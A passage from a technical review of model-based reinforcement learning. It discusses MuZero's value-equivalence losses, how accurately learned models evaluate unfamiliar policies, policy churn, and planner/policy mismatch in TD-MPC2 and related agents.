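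However, MuZero trains a single value estimate on all the replayed data, rather than a separate value function for each old policy, so its targets mix the rewards that older policies earned with later estimates. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze updates these targets by rerunning the search on old positions with the latest network. It uses the new search result as the policy target in 80% of updates, and takes the value estimate at the end of each target from a recent network. The model then learns about actions that the current policy has abandoned, but mostly what they are worth if the agent follows the current policy afterwards.

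Reanalyze reached a median human-normalized score of 731% after 200 million frames per game, higher than either version in the past-policies experiment after 500 million. The implementations differ in many other ways, including the number of simulations per move, so the difference can't be attributed to replay alone.

### Whether minimising the bound minimises the error

An upper bound can fall while the quantity it bounds stays the same or rises, as the two coin-flip models show. Both have the right transitions and differ only in their rewards, yet the one with the lower MuZero loss has the higher PVE loss. A separate problem is that random transitions keep the MuZero loss above zero even for the true model. After one step of "always continue", the agent is in a state worth either 1.455 or 0. The best single prediction is the average, 0.727, and its mean squared error is 0.529. Multiplying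 this error by C gives a bound far above zero, so the inequality cannot establish that a model is accurate, even when the model is perfect.

For a deterministic model, this noise adds the same amount to the loss whatever the model predicts, so 0.727 still gives the lowest loss. The noise becomes harmful when the model is stochastic.

Voelcker and colleagues study this case with a family of losses that includes MuZero's loss and IterVAML, which Farahmand proposed in 2018. They call a loss uncalibrated if minimising it can select a model or value function that does not minimise the error the designer cares about. A variance correction removes one bias, described earlier, which favours models with too little randomness.

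MuZero's loss has a second bias because it trains the value estimate as well as the model. Suppose the agent has a perfect stochastic model of "always continue". After one step, the model and the environment each land in "open" or "end" with equal probability, independently of each other. Training then adjusts the value of the model's state towards the value of the environment's state. Whichever state the model lands in, the target is 1.455 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the estimates for both states move towards 0.727. Their average is right, but a planner can't use them to tell the two states apart. MuZero's full loss also has a term for the starting state, before the model predicts anything, but this moves the estimates only part of the way back towards their correct values. *λ-models* (2023) had already proved that the correct Bellman update does not minimise this kind of loss when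 transitions are random, even under favourable assumptions.

The variance correction does not remove the second bias, because it guarantees only that the average value is right. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss only to train the model and training the value function separately. A standard method compares the value estimate for an observed state with the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

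### Deterministic models of random environments

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it avoids both biases. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can represent a random environment well enough for a single step and a single value function, provided that the states form a connected space and the functions involved are continuous. A continuous value function on a connected space takes every value between any two of its values, so some state has exactly the average value needed. In the two-state example, the model would need an extra hidden state with a value of 0.727, between the values of the states for "open" and "end".

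This result does not necessarily hold for several policies. Under the coin-flip policy, the state reached by continuing should be worth half of 1.161, or about 0.58, but the same hidden state must also be worth 0.727 under the other policy. A point midway between "open" and "end" gives both values if each value function changes linearly along the line between them. With other value functions, a state that has the right value under one policy may have the wrong value under another.

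Several later MuZero-type systems add a loss that compares the predicted hidden state with the encoding of the next observation. This helps the model learn before the value estimates are accurate, for example when rewards are rare. But when transitions are random, the loss pushes a deterministic model towards the average encoding of the possible next observations. The value of that average encoding equals the average value only if value is a linear function of the encoding, plus a constant. Otherwise, this loss and the value loss favour different models.

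### Experiments with the corrected losses

Voelcker and colleagues first tested the losses on 1,000 small, randomly generated decision problems. They limited the rank of the models, gave them the true rewards and measured how accurately the models evaluated one fixed policy. When transitions were almost deterministic, the correction made no difference to the IterVAML-style loss. As the environments became more random, the corrected version gave the lowest value error, ahead of both the uncorrected version and maximum likelihood. The MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic environments, because the models started out highly random. Correcting it helped less when the environment had little randomness, since training tended to get stuck.

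The second set of experiments used seven simulated control tasks with humanoid and dog-like bodies. On the humanoid tasks, the correction clearly improved results for stochastic models trained with the MuZero-style loss. It made less difference for those trained with the IterVAML-style loss, which risks biasing only the model. Deterministic models trained with the IterVAML-style loss did best overall on the humanoid tasks. On the dog tasks, the correction mattered less, and stochastic models outperformed deterministic ones even though the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that randomness in the model makes it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors.

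## What trained models do with policies they were not trained on

A game score depends on the search, the learned policy and the value estimates as well as the model. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues tested how well the model alone evaluates policies by comparing its predictions with the real environment. MuZero's models were most accurate for the policy that was collecting their training data. When He and colleagues let the search explore freely with these models, planning failed in two of the three tasks.

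### Measuring the error in value

The three tasks are balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. All three are deterministic and show the agent the full state. He and colleagues saved each agent's networks at several points in training.

| Task | Agents | Training steps | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 30 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Lunar Lander | 30 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
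| Breakout | 20 | 500,000 | 5 |

(The text gives 20 agents for Breakout, but the list of settings shows only ten random seeds.)

Each measurement starts from a real state and a fixed sequence of actions. The experimenters add up the discounted rewards that the sequence earns in the environment and, separately, those that the model predicts. The absolute difference between the two sums is the value prediction error. For a policy, they average the differences over the sequences it might produce before taking the absolute value, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. The horizon is the number of actions in the sequence. In each task, the longest horizon equals the number of steps the model predicts ahead during training.

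Applying h Bellman updates to a starting guess of 0 also gives the discounted sum of h rewards. The experiment therefore tests order-h value equivalence with only the zero function in V, and a proper value equivalent model can fail it. In the two-state model where continuing gives a reward of 1.455 and ends the episode, the error for "always continue" is 0.655 at a horizon of 1 and 0.295 at a horizon of 2, although the policy's long-run value is exactly right. The test is still fair for MuZero, because MuZero's loss compares predicted and actual rewards at every step.

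### Errors grow as behaviour becomes less familiar

At short horizons, the models predicted the behaviour policy's rewards almost perfectly. The error grew with the horizon in all three tasks, even though the models had been trained to predict at least that far ahead. He and colleagues conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that supplied their data. This result does not settle whether the models are proper value equivalent, but it shows that training fell short of its targets. The paper reports the size of the errors only in plots.

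The next experiment compared likely and unlikely behaviour from the same states. The experimenters tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks, or 256 sequences per state in each task. They ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the worse the model predicted its rewards. This pattern seemed to grow stronger with training, possibly because the behaviour policy became more deterministic and the data less varied.

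Differences in how hard sequences are to predict probably don't explain the whole pattern. Unlikely sequences might be harder to predict, because a good pilot avoids actions that lead to a crash, and a crash changes the reward abruptly. A third experiment used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point. If some policies were just harder to predict, they would have given the largest errors for every model.

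Early models were especially poor at evaluating later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits how much planning can improve the agent, since a deeper search will not find a better policy if the model doesn't assign it a higher value. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for two policies to earn noticeably different rewards. At a horizon of 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three tasks, and models again tended to give inaccurate values for policies from other points in training.

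### Searching with and without the learned policy

In MuZero's search, the bonus for trying an action is proportional to the probability the learned policy gives it. After 50 simulations from a state, an untried action with 1% probability has a bonus of about 0.09. If the search instead gave four actions equal probability, the bonus would be about 2.2. The learned policy therefore keeps the search away from actions the agent rarely takes, which are also the ones the model predicts badly.

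To find out how much this matters, He and colleagues replaced the learned policy's probabilities with equal ones. They also removed the value network from the search and estimated values by taking random actions in the model, so that the results would depend on the model's own predictions.

| Task | Search with equal probabilities | Search guided by the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Partly works, but far worse than with the true model | Beats the learned policy, given enough simulations |
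| Lunar Lander | Fails | Beats the learned policy, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails | Does not beat the learned policy |

The same search did much better when it used the true environment instead of the model, so the model's errors caused the poor results. But this test was harder than normal use of MuZero. The random actions continued for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, well beyond the five or ten steps used in training, and random behaviour is very different from the behaviour the model was trained on. When MuZero used its value network, it played substantially better than its learned policy alone for most of training.

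Results from Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps support the explanation. When the learned policy guided the search, the simulated sequences stayed closer to that policy, and the model's value errors on them were smaller. He et al. speculate that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving the networks a more powerful way to represent values and policies, and that it contributes little to finding new behaviour. They warn against extending their results to systems that add other losses. The tasks were also small and deterministic, so the results don't cover errors caused by random transitions.

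### Why the errors do not always spoil the search

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues studied larger games: Go on a 9 × 9 board, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained each model together with a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a board position or a screen image. They ran the final model on 500 games from the end of training and 500 from the beginning. Errors were generally larger on the early games, in line with He and colleagues' results. But both the states and the policy were unfamiliar in the early games, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

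A model can still predict accurate values in unfamiliar states. Near the end of a Gomoku game, the search often continues past a winning move and simulates moves that could not be played. The decoded boards became blurry, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the end of the game.

Guei and colleagues also suggest that a search can work with inaccurate values because it ranks actions by an average of many predictions, and errors in opposite directions cancel. In Go, averages over 15 or more predicted steps were much closer to the truth than single values. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests the model's errors there mostly had the same sign.

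Averaging removes only errors that vary around zero. The search keeps returning to the actions that look best, so if the model overvalues a whole line of play, the search will spend more simulations there and the average will stay too high. This may partly explain why larger searches helped in some games and hurt in others. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already had the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the agents had trained with only 18 simulations per move, and their performance fell once the search reached thousands.

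### How fast policies change during training

He and colleagues compared policies from widely separated points in training. Measurements on other Atari agents suggest that a policy can also change a great deal in a single update. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two model-free agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, whose greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated value. After each network update, they counted how often that action had changed in states from the agent's stored experience. On average, it changed in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2.

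Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was about one. At that rate, the greedy action in each state changes about a million times over ten million updates. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the action in about 5% of states, which means that much of the change did not improve the policy.

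These numbers complicate the choice of Π. DoubleDQN makes an update every 16 frames, or 225 updates per minute of play at 60 frames a second, so the agent's policy changes within a single game. The bound for nearby policies does not help, because a greedy policy that switches its action in even one state counts as maximally distant. The effect on value may be much smaller. Training methods that widen the gap in value between the best action and the others reduced the churn, which suggests that many of the switches are between actions of similar estimated value. However, few of the switches were between actions with identical effects.

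Churn arises because training a neural network on some states also changes its outputs for others. In the experiments, it dropped sharply when only a linear layer was still being trained. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that changes in the value estimates cause changes in the policy, and vice versa. MuZero chooses its actions by search, so its policy may change at a different rate.

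Rapid policy change also has a benefit, because it makes the training data more varied. DoubleDQN often learned well without deliberate exploration, but its performance collapsed in most games when Schaul and colleagues also made it act with an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames. A model trained on data from a rapidly changing policy would learn from the results of more actions than any single version of that policy would take.

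### When the planner and the learned policy differ

In robot control, the agent's own planner can create the mismatch. *TD-MPC2* (2023) describes a widely studied agent that samples short sequences of actions at every step, some of them from a learned policy. It scores each sequence by adding its model's predicted rewards to a value estimate for the last predicted state. It then shifts its sampling towards the best sequences and repeats the process a few times before carrying out the first action.

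The value estimate is for the learned policy, so each score is an estimate for a policy that follows the planned actions for three steps and the learned policy after that. But because the agent plans again at every step, it never switches to the learned policy, and all its data come from the planner. The agent's value estimates for the learned policy can be poor because it rarely observes what that policy would do.

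Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured how poor these estimates were. They compared the estimated value of the learned policy with the average return it actually earned over 100 episodes:

| Task | Numbers in each action | Error in value |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, slide task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

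All four errors were overestimates. They tend to be larger when the agent controls more joints, though the two humanoid tasks have the same number of joints and very different errors.

A small example by Lin and colleagues shows why experience may not correct such an error. A network of six states has two exits, and the agent overestimates the value of one of them. Starting from the left side, a planner that looks one step ahead finds a reward of 10 on the way to the other exit and always goes there. It never visits the overvalued exit, so the estimate stays wrong and misleads the agent when it starts from the right. An agent that followed only its value estimates would go to the overvalued exit at once and learn its true value.

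Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, but it is weaker evidence than the measurements. They prove that if the planner earns more than the learned policy, the two must choose different actions with at least a certain probability in some state. This inequality is close to a rearrangement of the bound for nearby policies. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, even a gap of 50 in value guarantees a probability of only 0.0025. Planning a few steps ahead also guarantees little protection from bad value estimates. Their bound on the effect of those errors for a three-step plan is γ² times the bound for an agent that looks one step ahead, or 0.98 times at the same γ.

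In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) independently confirmed the gap between TD-MPC2's learned policy and the full agent by running the policy without the planner. The policy did about as well as the full agent at making a simple two-legged walker run, but much worse with the humanoid and the dog. In those two cases, the planner's value estimates describe a weaker policy than the one the agent follows.

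A model can also underestimate returns when it evaluates a policy better than the one it was trained on. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a test in which a version of TD-MPC2 trained without its planner estimated the returns of a much stronger policy for the running dog. It greatly underestimated them and gave nearly the same value to every episode. Training with the planner reduced the errors, probably because the planner's random samples had led the agent to try better actions.

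### Keeping the learned policy close to the planner

One remedy is to keep the two policies similar. Lin and colleagues add a term to the learned policy's training objective that favours actions the planner was likely to choose in the recorded data. They don't restrict the planner because they think doing so would hamper exploration. The value estimates became much more accurate in all four tasks in the table. After two million steps, the average return was more than double that of TD-MPC2 on a set of humanoid tasks, but only slightly higher on seven other dog and humanoid tasks.

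Most of the performance seems to come from favouring familiar actions. In two tasks, Lin and colleagues trained a version whose policy learned only to copy the recorded actions, not to maximise value, and it did almost as well.

BMPC, an agent from Wang and colleagues, also trains its policy by imitation, but it reruns the planner on some stored states so that the policy imitates updated plans. It learns the policy's value from steps that the policy takes inside the model, so the model has to predict accurately what happens under the current policy. Looking one step ahead worked best, probably because the model had trained on short sequences and its errors accumulated over longer ones. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) makes the strength of the policy's pull toward the planner's actions adjustable. At zero, the policy's training objective is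 the same as TD-MPC2's.

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) compares several of these agents. It also includes BOOM, which imitates the planner's actions but gives more weight to those with high estimated values. The paper's own agent, PL-MPC, makes three changes to TD-M(PC)². It learns values from longer stretches of real reward, gives more weight to actions from successful episodes, and lowers a plan's score when its value networks disagree about the final state. The averages below come from the paper's scores for each task.

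| Agent | 13 humanoid tasks | 4 dog and humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 362 | 549 |
| BMPC | 527 | 943 |
| BOOM | 667 | 937 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 674 | 882 |
| PL-MPC | 702 | 941 |

All the agents that tie the policy to the planner did better than TD-MPC2, though on the 13 humanoid tasks they trained for three million steps and TD-MPC2 trained for two million. The ranking among these agents depends on the tasks, as BMPC has the best average on the four tasks and the worst on the 13.

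PL-MPC's lead over TD-M(PC)² on the 13 tasks comes entirely from two, a hurdles task and a hard balancing task. On the other 11, PL-MPC averages 752 and TD-M(PC)² averages 769. PL-MPC's results on the two tasks also varied widely between runs, at 387 ± 255 for balancing. When Boyalakuntla and colleagues removed the penalty for disagreement between value networks, the balancing score fell from 387 to 206 and the hurdles score from 466 to 296. This suggests that penalizing uncertain estimates helps, at least in combination with the other changes. Learning from longer stretches of reward helped with balancing, but the hurdles score was higher without it.

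These scores are for complete agents, so a higher score doesn't show that the model has become more accurate about unfamiliar behaviour. In terms of value equivalence, tying the policies together leaves Π small and keeps the agent close to that set. The drawback is that the agent may pass over a better policy because it has little data on it.

### Losses that tie predictions to observations

Another approach is to train the model to predict more than reward, value and policy. He and colleagues suggest that the additional losses might help a model generalise when data are scarce, because they provide a richer training signal. One such loss is the consistency loss, which compares hidden states and is used in several later MuZero-type systems. Another is the reconstruction loss, which compares the observation with a decoder's reconstruction of it from the hidden state.

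Guei and colleagues varied the reconstruction and consistency losses in Go and Breakout and found no clear trend in playing strength. Averaged over four strengths of the reconstruction loss, Breakout agents scored 371 points with a consistency loss and 350 without it. In Go, the averages were 1,004 with the consistency loss and 1,021 without it, on a rating scale where a MuZero agent without a decoder scores 1,000. The consistency loss made the decoded images in Breakout much clearer, so a model can get better at predicting the screen without the agent playing much better.

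These losses do not remove the problem of unfamiliar behaviour either. The Atari models in Guei and colleagues' main analysis used both, yet their errors were generally larger on games from early in training, and very large searches still hurt play in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. TD-MPC2, the agent with the value error of 2,159%, also has a consistency loss. That loss trains the model to predict what follows the recorded actions, but not what would follow the learned policy's other actions.

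*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) addresses this gap more directly. Its training method adds comparisons between the action the agent took and actions it could have taken instead. Adding the method to two existing world models improved planning and substantially reduced the difference between the planned and actual results of the chosen actions.

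### Fresh data and models that know the policy

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting data with the current policy and retraining the model. He et al. compared models across training steps and found that each was most accurate for the policy from the same step, which suggests that this works. But the model always lags behind, because the agent has to evaluate policies it hasn't followed yet in order to improve, and it gets data from a new policy only after choosing it.

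Data from a good policy are a poor substitute for data an agent collects itself. Schaul and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which a copy of a successful agent continued training on data generated by the original's fixed policy. The copy became unstable and sometimes collapsed, likely because its estimates for untried actions drifted and it could not correct them by trying those actions.

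Replanning on old data takes fewer resources but only partly solves the problem. Methods that imitate a planner usually repeat the search for at least 99% of the stored samples in each training update. Wang and colleagues cut this to 0.8% by saving and reusing the new plans, and the policy learned about as efficiently. Replanning updates the agent's choices but provides no new information about what untried actions would do.

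A designer could also give the model a description of the policy as an input. This would help deterministic models of random environments, which otherwise need one hidden state to have the right value under every policy. With this input, the model can predict a different hidden state for each policy. It still has to extrapolate to policies missing from its training data, so the range of policies in that data matters as much as before.

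*Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that corrects an existing robot policy while the robot is working. The model trains on recordings of that policy and on play data, which cover a broader range of actions. The planner samples actions close to those the policy would take and looks for states from which the policy is likely to succeed. Staying close to the policy reduced, but did not eliminate, the planner's exploitation of errors in the model.
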